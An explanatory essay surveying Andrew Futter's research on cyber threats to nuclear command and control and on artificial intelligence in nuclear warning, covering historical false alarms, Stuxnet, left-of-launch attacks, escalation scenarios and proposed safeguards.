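# Andrew Futter on cyber threats, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons

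## Andrew Futter's work and the problem of controlling nuclear weapons

Andrew Futter is Professor of International Politics at the University of Leicester in England. He studies how new technology, from missile defences to computer hacking, changes the risk of nuclear war. According to The Third Nuclear Age's *Project Lead* page, he finished a doctorate at the University of Birmingham in 2011, joined Leicester as a lecturer in January 2012 and became a full professor in 2020. His early work was on American missile defence. The UK Economic and Social Research Council then funded his research on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, and the European Research Council funded a five-year project on what he calls the third nuclear age (both are listed in the University of Leicester's *Professor Andrew Futter* profile). He also directs Leicester's Leverhulme Centre for Humanity and Space, which opened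 in 2026.

His main works, in order:

- *Ballistic Missile Defence and US National Security Policy* (2013): how missile defence became a normal part of American policy.
- "Advanced US conventional weapons and nuclear abolition" (2013, with Benjamin Zala): why American strength in non-nuclear weapons gets in the way of disarmament.
- *The Politics of Nuclear Weapons* (2015): a general introduction.
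- Futter's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016): a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think-tank, and the clearest short statement of his views on hacking.
- "The danger of using cyber-attacks to counter nuclear threats" (2016): a warning to governments tempted to do the hacking themselves.
- *Hacking the Bomb* (2018): the argument of the 2016 paper at book length.
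- Futter's *'Cyber' semantics* (2018): a case against the word "cyber".
- "Explaining the nuclear challenges posed by emerging and disruptive technology" (2021): a survey of new systems, artificial intelligence among them.
- "Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age" (2021, with Zala): on non-nuclear weapons that threaten nuclear forces.
- "Disruptive technology and nuclear risks" (2022): which of the new dangers are really new.
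- Futter's *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age* (2022): the same concerns applied to disarmament.
- *The Global Third Nuclear Age*: a later book by Futter and his project team.

### Always and never

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. Much of deterrence theory rests on second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If two rivals both have this ability, neither gains by striking first. Strategists call this strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more arms. Futter observes that most earlier advances in weaponry made second-strike forces more secure and so reinforced deterrence.

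Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable because an opponent knows where they are. A state can plan to fire them when its sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. This posture, called launch on warning, makes retaliation depend on the quality of the warning and leaves little time to check it. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes, and that of a submarine-launched missile at possibly much less. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to the recent addition of such an option to the American war plan. Warning systems were "just not good enough", he wrote in a memo later published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. He added that the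 missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

The American political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want weapons that will always work when they give the order (positive control) and will never go off without it (negative control). A coded lock on a warhead, known as a permissive action link, prevents the crew from arming the weapon without a code from higher command. This protects against a rogue officer or a thief, but if an enemy strike destroys the headquarters that holds the code, the crew is left with an intact weapon it cannot use. Handing out codes in advance would solve that problem but remove much of the lock's protection.

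Futter considers this tension permanent. A weapon that someone must be able to fire at short notice can never be as safe as engineers could otherwise make it, and anyone who wants to interfere can try to either prevent a launch or cause one.

### Accidents before hackers

Computers have been part of nuclear command and control from the beginning, and Futter argues that they had already made it fragile before hacking became a concern. In his account, cyber threats aggravate this problem more than they create a new one.

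Futter takes the explanation from normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed for high-risk technologies such as nuclear power plants. Perrow looked at systems whose parts interact in ways their designers cannot fully foresee and which are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anybody can step in. He argued that some serious accidents are a normal product of such designs, and that extra safety devices do not reliably help because each one adds parts and interactions of its own. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in 1993 and remarked that, from its standpoint, the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation or war is surprising. Futter thinks there is perhaps no better example of a complex, tightly coupled system than nuclear command and control, especially where a state is ready to launch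 on warning.

His best-known case is a false alarm at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs missile warning from inside a mountain in Colorado. Futter writes that in October 1979 NORAD's computers reported that a submarine off the west coast had launched a missile, and that nuclear missiles across the country went on alert. He attributes the alarm to a technician who had loaded a training tape by mistake. The official record instead contains two alarms, five weeks apart, which Futter seems to have combined.

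The October alarm occurred on the 3rd, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo written that day, Odom (1979) described a telephone call at four in the morning telling him that one of three west-coast radars was reporting, with high confidence, a missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He had four or five minutes to consider what to do. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted impact time passed, and the duty officer decided not to bring in the defense secretary. Odom offered the episode as background to his worries about the war plan.

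The "tape" story comes from the incident of 9 November, when NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion even of this incident. Software that simulated a Soviet attack, which was being used to test NORAD's new computers, had somehow crossed into the live display. The head of NORAD, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

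The claim that nuclear missiles were put on alert is also doubtful. In a report that Odom forwarded with a covering note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had judged the attack spurious in under six minutes and that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Brown had good reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing within days of the event, and Futter decades later. The correction doesn't weaken Futter's thesis and probably strengthens it, because a leak between test and live systems that investigators could not explain is much closer to what Perrow had in mind than one person's mistake with a tape.

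The June 1980 case is better documented, and Futter has its outline right. NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of test messages to show that the line was working. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a 46-cent chip failed in the device that put the messages together, and 2s began to replace some of the zeros. In Hart and Goldwater's account, the display at the bomber force's headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m., and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. When headquarters telephoned NORAD, the staff there had no sign of a launch, because the fault affected only the outgoing messages, which they could not see. Three days later NORAD reproduced the error while looking for its source, and the crews started their engines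 again.

The false warning therefore came through a safeguard for positive control, a device meant to guarantee that a real warning would get through. Until the repair, the bomber headquarters had orders to alert its aircraft at any indication of attack. Afterwards, in most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. This involves a similar trade-off, because it makes a false alert less likely but slows the response a little if the attack is real.

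Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come anywhere near nuclear war in June 1980, saying that people had corrected the machines' errors. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO testimony four years later described forces that "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' figures support their view. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America. Four alarms in that period went up to the next level, and none ever reached the conference that includes the president.

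Sagan's answer, as the National Security Archive summarises it, is that the timing was lucky. Officers might have been more on edge if the same false data had arrived during a confrontation with Moscow or alongside a Soviet missile test. That seems right, if incomplete. The checks worked every time, but they were never tested in a crisis.

Futter's most recent case involved a fault on the weapons side rather than a false sighting of an attack. In October 2010, he reports, the US Air Force lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles after a computer circuit card came loose. Futter, who relies on the journalist Eric Schlosser, suggests that the missiles could have been open to unauthorised launch while they were out of contact, but the incident does not show that anyone else could have taken control of them. It does show that a small hardware fault can cut commanders off from a large number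 of weapons at once.

### From accident to attack

Futter links accidental faults to hacking by quoting the computer scientist Peter Neumann: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." He reasons that complex programs contain more errors than simple ones, and that intruders get in mainly through errors. As a state adds code to its warning systems, communications and weapons, it therefore makes them more likely to fail on their own and gives attackers more ways to disable the weapons or cause their use.

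Neumann's qualification "often" matters because the NORAD alarms show that bad data in the right place can make a nuclear attack appear on a commander's screen, but not that an outsider could put the data there. Futter accepts that nuclear systems are among the best protected of all and almost certainly not connected to the internet, and that hacking directly into weapons software would probably be very difficult. But isolation is not complete protection, since the Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was also cut off from the internet.

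The accidents also understate the danger in another way. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers of June 1980 recognized the data as false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different things. The last two clues came from the randomness of a broken chip, and a deliberate deception need not be random. The strongest clue was that the sensors had detected nothing. American warning relied on two physically different kinds of sensor, satellites that see the heat of a rocket motor and radars that track the missile itself, and a deceiver would have to account for both. The senators also raised a concern on the "always" side of Feaver's dilemma, asking whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

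### What counts as cyber

Futter therefore defines "cyber" broadly. He applies it to all measures meant to attack, disrupt or exploit activities that involve computers, networks, software and hardware, and the people who use them, and he also includes unintended faults. Some writers limit the term to operations through computer networks. Futter then divides this broad field using seven distinctions, four of which are the most important.

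| Distinction | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or logical | Destroying a warning radar or cutting a communications link | Malicious software in a warning computer |
| Direct or indirect | Spying on or sabotaging the nuclear system itself | Corrupting the information the system relies on |
| Inherent fault or deliberate attack | A programming error that causes a false alarm | An adversary who exploits that error |
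| Actual or feared compromise | Infected or damaged equipment | A belief that equipment may be infected, true or not |

The others separate attacks on society at large from attacks on nuclear systems, attacks on machines from attacks on their operators, and remote attacks from attacks by people close to the system.

The last row of the table is the best argument for the broad approach. A government that suspects its missiles have been tampered with may behave dangerously even if nobody has touched them, and a definition limited to actual intrusions would leave that out. The broad approach also suits an officer who sees a strange reading and has to act before anyone knows whether a bug or an enemy caused it.

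Used this broadly, the word "cyber" conveys little. It covers both a missile strike on a radar station and a badly written line of code. Futter's own terms are also hard to reconcile. He defines the threat as measures "designed to" do harm and includes bugs in his framework, but says in a footnote that bugs are not cyber attacks. This breadth makes claims about trends difficult to interpret. A claim that the cyber threat to nuclear weapons is growing could mean more software errors, more capable intruders or more suspicion between governments. Each calls for different evidence and a different remedy: better testing for errors, tighter security against intruders, and diplomacy to reduce suspicion. The distinctions can resolve this ambiguity, but only if writers specify which meaning they intend each time, and using a single word makes that easy to omit.

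By 2018 Futter had come to think that security studies should drop the word "cyber" and return to the terms that computer scientists developed in the 1990s. Futter argued that the word has no agreed meaning and that its vagueness feeds hype, straw-man arguments and bad policy. *Hacking the Bomb*, published the same year, still has "Cyber Threats" in its subtitle. A better vocabulary might not settle much, because *Contesting "Cyber"* (2017), a paper from the Washington think-tank New America, traces the word's inconsistent use to disputes over its meaning as well as to confusion. For example, Futter's 2016 paper notes that Russia and China prefer to speak of "information" where Western governments say "cyber".

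## Cyber attacks on nuclear weapons and the danger of using them

Futter's 2016 paper ranks the things hackers might do to nuclear weapons. Espionage is the most common, while sabotage is rarer but worries him more. A launch or explosion caused by hackers is the worst case, but he thinks it is the least likely. According to Taheran's (2018) summary in *December 2018 Books of Note*, *Hacking the Bomb* warns governments that the digital age calls for new ways of managing nuclear weapons and that a norm of hacking them would be dangerous.

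### Disabling and enabling attacks

Futter sorts cyber attacks on nuclear weapons by purpose. In a disabling attack, hackers try to stop the weapons from working, for instance by blocking the communications that carry launch orders. In an enabling attack, they try to cause a launch or explosion. They might do this by reaching the weapons directly or by spoofing a warning system, feeding it false information that its operators take as real.

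Futter expects states to prefer attacks that disable nuclear weapons. A government gains if a rival's missiles fail but has little reason to set them off, since it would probably be the target. A terrorist group has no nuclear rival to disarm and may want the explosion itself, or a war between its enemies. In *Managing the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (2019), Futter adds that states have more time and money for cyber attacks on nuclear weapons, and that hacking may not be a terrorist's most useful tool.

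Because of the always/never dilemma, a defence against one kind of attack can weaken protection against the other. In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) argues that the United States and Russia have put usability first, which leaves more openings for anyone trying to start a war.

The two categories describe what the attacker intends, which may differ from what happens. A state that blinds a rival's radars to prevent a missile launch could frighten the rival into launching. Much of Futter's case against hacking nuclear weapons depends on this possibility.

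### What the past cases show

The first of Futter's main cases is known as the Cuckoo's Egg. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator, discovered that a German hacker named Markus Hess had broken into many American research and military computers. Hess was working for the KGB and looking for information on nuclear weapons and President Reagan's missile defence programme. The evidence is good, since Stoll tracked Hess himself and wrote a book about it. It shows that a foreign intelligence service was using networks to look for nuclear secrets in the 1980s, but not that Hess came near the controls of a weapon, and Futter doesn't suggest that he did.

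Futter lists more than a dozen later espionage cases, some of them weaker examples than others. In 2008, malware from a memory stick left in a car park got into classified American networks that had no connection to the internet. In 2011, a program called Zeus targeted contractors working on Britain's Trident submarines. The list also includes China's theft of design information for the W88, an American warhead, but Futter does not explain what part computers played in it.

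A spy may want to learn what a weapon can do, find a way to defeat it, copy it, or prepare to sabotage it. The victim often can't tell which, because the intrusions look alike. Herbert Lin, an American cyber security specialist, discusses this problem in a 2021 book with the same title as Futter's paper. In one of his scenarios, a government finds a spy in its nuclear networks and concludes that an attack has begun. Even spying, the most common and mildest threat in Futter's ranking, could therefore be dangerous at the wrong moment.

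The Syrian case is less certain. In 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site at al-Kibar. The jets were not stealthy, yet Syria's air defences did not detect them. Futter repeats an explanation from the trade magazine *Aviation Week* that a program called Suter had let its operators see what the Syrian radars saw and then take control of them. He calls this "alleged" and admits that it remains unclear how Suter worked. He infers from the case that nuclear warning and communications systems would be obvious targets in a crisis. That is a sensible worry, but hiding a few jets from Syria's air defence radars is a much smaller task than hiding a missile attack from a nuclear power's satellites and radars, or making them show an attack that isn't happening.

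The evidence for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the firmest of the three. It probably entered the isolated plant on a USB drive carried by an unwitting employee. One of its architects told the journalist David Sanger that the Iranians were expected to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". In 2016 Futter knew of no other cyber attack that had directly damaged a nuclear facility. He stresses that Stuxnet killed nobody, took years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant, and may have delayed Iran only temporarily. It proved that hackers could break isolated machinery, but that machinery made nuclear fuel, and no comparable attack on a warhead or launch system has come to light.

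These cases fit Futter's ranking, with many thefts, a few acts of sabotage and no launches. But they are only the cases that became public, and a government that had tampered with a rival's missiles would keep quiet about it. Dennis, a US Navy information-warfare officer, praised *Hacking the Bomb* as a well-researched reference, but Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Book Review of "Hacking the Bomb"*, observed that secrecy had prevented Futter from verifying some of his arguments. The Indian general Rajeev Sabherwal (2019), in his review of the book, noted the lack of primary data on attacks but found it understandable. Futter interviewed officials for the project, often in confidence, so readers can't check what they told him.

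### Whether a serious attack still needs a state

In 2016 Futter thought that destructive attacks were much more likely to come from states or other powerful actors than from ordinary hackers. His model was Stuxnet, which required long preparation and scarce expertise. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change this by making some of that expertise easier to obtain.

In *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology*, an EU-funded primer for officials, Futter (2021) imagined AI helping attackers find weaknesses in sensitive nuclear systems. He still expected disabling attacks to come mainly from states. Both can be true only if smaller groups do not obtain such tools, or if a lack of expertise was never the main obstacle for them.

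A direct attack on nuclear command would take more than expertise. An attacker who wanted to repeat Stuxnet would still need a way into an isolated system and detailed knowledge of what was inside. Futter's reasoning looks weaker for the systems around the weapons. Cheaper attacks would be a real problem for contractors, suppliers and research laboratories, which hold useful secrets on more ordinary networks. Futter also assumed that terrorists would usually find other methods easier and cheaper than hacking, but that assumption becomes less safe if hacking gets cheaper.

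### Stopping missiles before launch

Military planners picture a missile attack as a timeline that runs from left to right, so anything done to a missile before it is fired is "left of launch". This includes cyber or electronic attacks on the missile, its guidance or the system that commands it. Interceptors, which try to hit the missile in flight, work to the right of launch. The Pentagon calls the combination full-spectrum missile defence.

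Supporters of attacking missiles before launch argue that the United States faces more kinds of missile than before and will never have enough interceptors, or enough money, to stop them all. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in April 2016 that such attacks would give leaders more options and reduce the burden on interceptors. Admiral Archer Macy, a former head of the military's joint missile defence organisation, said: "We cannot simply play catch." The Trump administration's 2019 Missile Defense Review kept the idea. In a post for the Oxford Research Group, Futter conceded that there was "undoubtedly some logic" in countering nuclear threats early, with Iran and North Korea as the obvious examples.

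The United States may have first tried cyber attacks on missiles in North Korea. On 4 March 2017 the *New York Times* reported a secret American cyber campaign against the country's missile programme, and many people suspected that it had caused a run of failed tests. Futter wrote in 2019 that such attacks "may have been the reason" for failures in 2017, but the article appeared before most of that year's tests, so it can't have covered them. By 2021 he was more guarded, writing only that the United States might have tried such attacks and that details were scarce.

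New missiles often fail without sabotage, and a failed launch looks much the same from outside whatever the cause. Supporters therefore cannot cite the North Korean failures as proof that the method works. The people behind Stuxnet were counting on the same confusion between sabotage and ordinary failure.

### Why Futter objects

Futter's first objection to using cyber attacks for missile defence is their timing. A defender fires an interceptor after the enemy has launched, but a cyber attack that has to work at the moment of launch usually requires breaking into the other side's networks long before, in peacetime. Missile defence then becomes a form of pre-emption. In the 2021 primer, Futter adds that even if nobody ever orders the attack, the other side may find the malware, or the intruders may set off something they did not intend.

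Russia and China, which were not the announced targets, can count American interceptors and estimate how well they work, but they can't count malware. The United States can't easily reassure them. In his slides about the book *Hacking The Bomb*, Futter points out that nuclear deterrence depends on letting an opponent see the weapons, whereas cyber capabilities lose their value once revealed. If Washington showed Moscow what it could do to North Korean missiles, Moscow would learn how to protect its own missiles and would still wonder what else Washington could do.

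A government in this position cannot be sure that its weapons will work, so Futter expects it to build more of them, keep them on higher alert, or plan to use them earlier in a crisis. China, with its smaller arsenal, might reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Higher alert leaves less time to catch an error or a deception, which makes everyone less safe, including the United States. Futter calls this a cyber-nuclear security dilemma. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others, whose reactions then threaten it. He also expects other countries to copy the American example. The United States could then lose a contest it had started, because its nuclear forces increasingly depend on software.

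The early steps of the argument are convincing, but the last one, from doubt to early use, is less so. "Use them or lose them" makes sense if a government believes that its missiles work today and might not tomorrow. If it suspects that malware is already inside them, firing early doesn't help, because the missiles may fail anyway. Such doubt could just as well make a leader more cautious, or lead to investment in different types of weapon so that a single flaw could not disable them all. The pressure to fire early is strongest when a state can see its communications or warning systems failing one after another, which is most likely in a crisis.

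### How a crisis could escalate

Futter adapted a list of escalation mechanisms from the American political scientist Stephen Cimbala. These mechanisms might combine in a clash between the United States and China, which Futter considered the most likely setting.

Suppose the American and Chinese navies exchange fire in the western Pacific. American forces attack the computer network that directs China's conventional missiles, as American planners have openly discussed doing. Analysts think China uses parts of the same command system for its nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders lose contact with some nuclear units and don't know whether the Americans meant to cut them off.

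If the failures spread, China's leaders may lose the ability to order retaliation, so they quickly send mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them. Washington sees the movement and thinks China is preparing to strike. It tries to explain that it attacked only conventional systems, but the message arrives late, or Beijing distrusts anything that comes through networks the Americans have entered. A former senior British official told Futter that signalling intentions clearly could be among the biggest problems cyber creates in a nuclear crisis.

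Then a third party breaks into an American warning network and leaves traces that point to China, a deception known as a false flag. Investigators could probably work out who did it, but neither government thinks it has enough time for that. Each government now believes the other is attacking its nuclear forces, though neither meant to attack the other's.

In a later article, Cimbala says leaders who doubt their information systems are "left groping for options". He also finds the mix of cyber and nuclear attack more alarming now that the American and Russian arsenals are smaller. That seems right, because a hidden flaw in a hundred missiles matters more to a state that has three hundred than to one that has thousands.

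Each step in the scenario is possible, but nobody knows how likely the whole chain is. In 2013 an Israeli war game that began with cyber attacks in a regional conflict brought the players representing the United States and Russia to the brink of war. A game's outcome depends on its designer's assumptions, so this result is suggestive at best. During the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers looked for confirmation before acting, though they were not in the middle of a war. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, if its leaders mean it, should also give them more reason to wait. Sabherwal recommended using case studies and war games to test Futter's assumptions about how states would respond, and such tests would be most useful for this scenario.

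### Nuclear threats against hackers

A government might try to prevent dangerous cyber attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed combining better defences with deterrence "anchored with U.S. nuclear weapons".

Futter thinks that threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks is a poor option for now. Even a severe cyber attack would probably do far less damage than one nuclear bomb, so the threat is out of proportion and an opponent may not believe it. The victim also has to know who attacked, and a government that retaliates with nuclear weapons on mistaken evidence can't undo the error. Futter also cites the arms control analyst Timothy Farnsworth's worry that such a policy would give other countries a new excuse to acquire nuclear weapons. He wants to combine threats of proportionate punishment with deterrence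 by denial, which means defending systems so well that attacking them isn't worthwhile, because he thinks denial is not enough by itself.

The American strategist Elbridge Colby took the opposite view in 2013. He argued that if China and Russia knew the United States would never consider a nuclear response, even to a massive cyber attack, they would have "a strong incentive to try to exploit that advantage". They could use the threat of cyber attack to coerce the United States and its allies.

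Colby's and Futter's positions are closer than they sound. Colby opposes promising never to respond to a cyber attack with nuclear weapons, while Futter opposes relying on the threat to do so. A government can avoid both by saying nothing definite, and Futter accepts that a nuclear response to an extreme attack is not impossible. Colby's argument is strongest for an attack that kills on a huge scale or cripples nuclear forces. It offers little against espionage and ordinary sabotage, which make up nearly all known cases. American policy has moved some way towards Colby's position. Lin notes that a nuclear review under the first Trump administration raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a strategically significant cyber attack.

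### Futter's remedies

Futter advises governments to keep nuclear systems simple, separate and secure. Simple means using only as much technology as the task needs. Separate means not sharing command systems with conventional forces. This separation would have prevented the first misunderstanding in the Pacific scenario. Secure means having better networks, staff training and teams that try to break in so that others can fix the weaknesses they find.

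Lin agrees with much of this but is less hopeful about simplicity. He wants designers to put security ahead of new functions, but he regards nuclear command as inevitably complex and thinks governments can only manage the tension between modernisation and security. Sabherwal complained that *Hacking the Bomb* had no concrete recommendations for nuclear policymakers. That is a little harsh, because separating nuclear from conventional command is a nuclear policy, though an expensive one.

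The simplicity of old equipment may be a reason to keep it. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2013 that some of the nuclear command system consisted of direct, hard-wired links that would be very difficult for outsiders to attack. A former official told Futter that Britain's nuclear firing chain was protected "precisely because it is so outdated". Lin adds that the existing American system has not failed catastrophically since 1985.

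But age protects mainly against remote intrusion, not against faults like the chip that failed in June 1980. Old systems can have security flaws too. Futter describes how investigators in the 1990s found a hidden way into the naval broadcast system that carried American launch orders. Governments also have good reasons to modernise, such as the efficiency and reliability that Lindsay (2019) mentions in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin's compromise, as American University's *Book Review* describes it, is to run the old and new systems side by side for a time, so that operators can check one against the other. This seems better than keeping the old system indefinitely or switching over at once, although somebody will have to decide which system to trust when their outputs differ.

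Lowering alert levels would give leaders more time to discover that a warning is false. In *Cyber threats and the challenge of de-alerting US and Russian nuclear forces*, Futter (2015) found the case for this increasingly urgent. Lin wants to move away from launch on warning on the grounds that bad data, from a fault or an attack, is more likely than a deliberate nuclear war. Anna Miskelley, the American University reviewer, sets out the objection that an enemy might be tempted to strike first if it expected retaliation to be slow. That objection is weaker for a country with submarines at sea, which can retaliate after its silos are destroyed. The political obstacle may be greater. Futter argues that governments that fear cyber attack will want their missiles on higher alert, which would make it harder to adopt lower alert levels in response to the same threat.

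His most ambitious proposal is a pledge not to target one another's nuclear command systems with cyber attacks. The 2021 primer urges European governments to promote it to Russia, the United States and possibly other nuclear-armed states. Bandyopadhyay objected that *Hacking the Bomb* offered no blueprint for such norms, and the details would indeed be hard to work out. Futter admits that the pledge would be "very difficult to monitor". Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but to check this pledge they would have to search a country's most secret networks, which would give them an excellent opportunity to spy.

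Espionage complicates the pledge further. If the pledge allows spying on nuclear command, a government that finds an intruder still won't know whether sabotage is coming. If it forbids spying, states must give up intelligence they value, with no good way to check whether others have done the same. The United States would also have to choose between the pledge and "left of launch", its effort to stop missiles before they are fired, at least for any country that signed.

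Verification is therefore not possible for now, but a pledge could still be useful. It would give each government a reason to restrain its own hackers, and it would make an intrusion, once discovered, harder to excuse as normal practice. *Risky Business*, an interview published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that no country benefits when hackers cause nuclear weapons to be used by mistake. Because they share this danger, the states involved could start by exchanging information about terrorists and other outside intruders, which would require much less trust than a promise to stay out of each other's networks.

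## Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning, targeting and command

Futter's writing on AI is part of a broader attempt to calm the debate about new military technology. In his 2021 primer, which covers AI and four other technologies, he complains that people confuse separate threats and assume the worst. For each technology, he asks what is new, what is an old problem in a new form, and what governments can do about it.

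Futter defines an emerging and disruptive technology as a weapon or support system that states have recently deployed or much improved, or soon could, and that might change how nuclear operations, deterrence or arms control work. The definition includes old ideas that have become more important, such as missile defence, which goes back to the 1940s.

Futter thinks the combined effect of these technologies matters more than any one of them. A better sensor, faster data analysis and a more accurate missile may each change little, but together they could let a state find a mobile missile launcher and hit it before it moves. He therefore advises analysts to study how a crisis could lead to nuclear use, rather than study each technology separately. The advice is sound, although his own primer covers each technology in a separate chapter.

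In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, Futter (2022) accepted that the dangers were growing but called the trends behind them "fundamentally political". What a government believes about a rival's future weapons may affect its behaviour as much as what those weapons can do, so talks can help even where no treaty is possible. This argument is persuasive about fears and misunderstandings, but less so where a technology changes what a country can do. If one country could find all of another's missiles, better relations would make an attack less likely but would not make the missiles less vulnerable.

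### Rules, learning and automation

The primer's chapter on AI draws on an essay that Futter wrote in October 2020 for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian think-tank. He describes AI as software that performs tasks for which a human would need intelligence. Some of it follows "if-then" rules written by programmers, such as an instruction to alert an officer if two sensors indicate a launch. Other systems learn their own rules from large sets of examples. Futter calls the first kind "narrow" and the second "general", but most specialists would also call a system that learns from examples narrow if it could do only one task, such as spotting missile launchers in photographs.

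In 2021 Futter wrote that most AI in nuclear systems was rule-based, because rules are predictable. He also placed automation on a continuum from machines that carry out fixed steps to autonomous systems that receive a goal and work out how to reach it.

Neither AI nor automation is new to nuclear forces. Both superpowers automated parts of their early warning during the Cold War, and Futter's main example is the Soviet "dead hand", though that system was more for retaliation than warning. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official, who still had to decide whether to launch.

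### Warning and the problem of rare events

Futter first discusses AI in warning and decision support, where software could sort sensor data, update target plans and give commanders a clearer picture of the situation. If this made warnings earlier and more reliable, leaders would have less reason to launch in a hurry, and the nuclear balance would be more stable. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also makes the case for using AI to give leaders more time to decide.

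Military planners often want AI to speed up decisions rather than to give leaders more time. Britain's defence ministry expects new technologies to "compress decision times dramatically", according to a strategy that Saltini (2023) quotes in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Faster analysis gives a leader more time to think only if commanders don't use the minutes saved to act sooner.

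Futter also names several limits. Learning systems need huge training datasets, and for some nuclear tasks there is very little data. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to rely on tests and simulations. Users may also be unable to tell how a system reached its answer. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that the internal workings of machine learning are generally incomprehensible to humans, and adds that bad training data still produces bad outputs.

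Even an excellent detector would have trouble with an event this rare. Take an invented example. A detector checks its data once a minute. It catches 999 of every 1,000 real attacks and raises a false alarm in only one of every million quiet minutes. A real attack comes once a century. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so the detector produces about 53 false alarms for every real one:

chance that an alarm is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 53) ≈ 2%

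The answer depends heavily on the circumstances, as a few variations show.

| Invented situation | Expected false alarms | Expected true alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, ordinary century | 53 | 1 | 2% |
| One detector, a tense week with a 1% chance of attack | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Two detectors that must agree, with unrelated errors | 0.00005 | 1 | Over 99.99% |
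| Two detectors that must agree, but share a tenth of their false alarms | 5 | 1 | 16% |

An officer should assume that a lone alarm is false in peacetime, but the same alarm could easily be real in a crisis. A second detector helps a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. American satellites and radars differed enough, but two machine-learning systems trained on the same simulated attacks might both be wrong at once.

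Futter expects people to trust AI systems either too much or too little. Trusting a machine's output too readily, known as automation bias, could lead to a launch on a false alarm (a failure of negative control). He also describes a "trust gap", in which users reject information because they can't see where it came from. This could lead officers to dismiss a real attack (a failure of positive control). Keeping a human in charge is therefore not enough to prevent these errors.

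In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, expects automation bias to be worst under time pressure and extreme stress. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 essay, suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it. That may be true of logistics or intelligence, but warning officers only ever see tests and false alarms. Such experience can teach them to distrust the system but is poor preparation for judging when to believe it.

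### Whether hidden forces can stay hidden

AI could also help to find hidden nuclear weapons. Futter imagines sensors on drones or swarms of drones, software that analyses their data as it arrives, and uncrewed weapons that attack the targets found. The main targets would be missiles on mobile launchers and submarines carrying nuclear missiles. States depend on these forces for a second strike, so getting better at finding them would be destabilising. The same tools could improve stability if inspectors used them to check compliance with arms control agreements.

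Specialists disagree about how vulnerable nuclear forces have become. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and missiles are making these forces harder to conceal. They call this a new era of counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. Critics replied in "New era or new error?" Futter cites both sides, along with John Gower, a retired British admiral who thinks Britain's missile submarines will remain protected. Futter concludes that some forces may have become more vulnerable, but that this varies by state.

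In an interview with Rodriguez, the analyst Nikita Lalwani points out that an attacker hoping to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a disarming strike would have to pinpoint all of it, including submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. If the rival had 100 launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6%, compared with about 60% if it had ten.

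This supports Futter's view that the answer varies by state. Small arsenals on land are in much more danger than large ones or submarines in the open ocean. It also shows why he worries about combinations, because an attacker with good missile defences might hope to shoot down the last five missiles.

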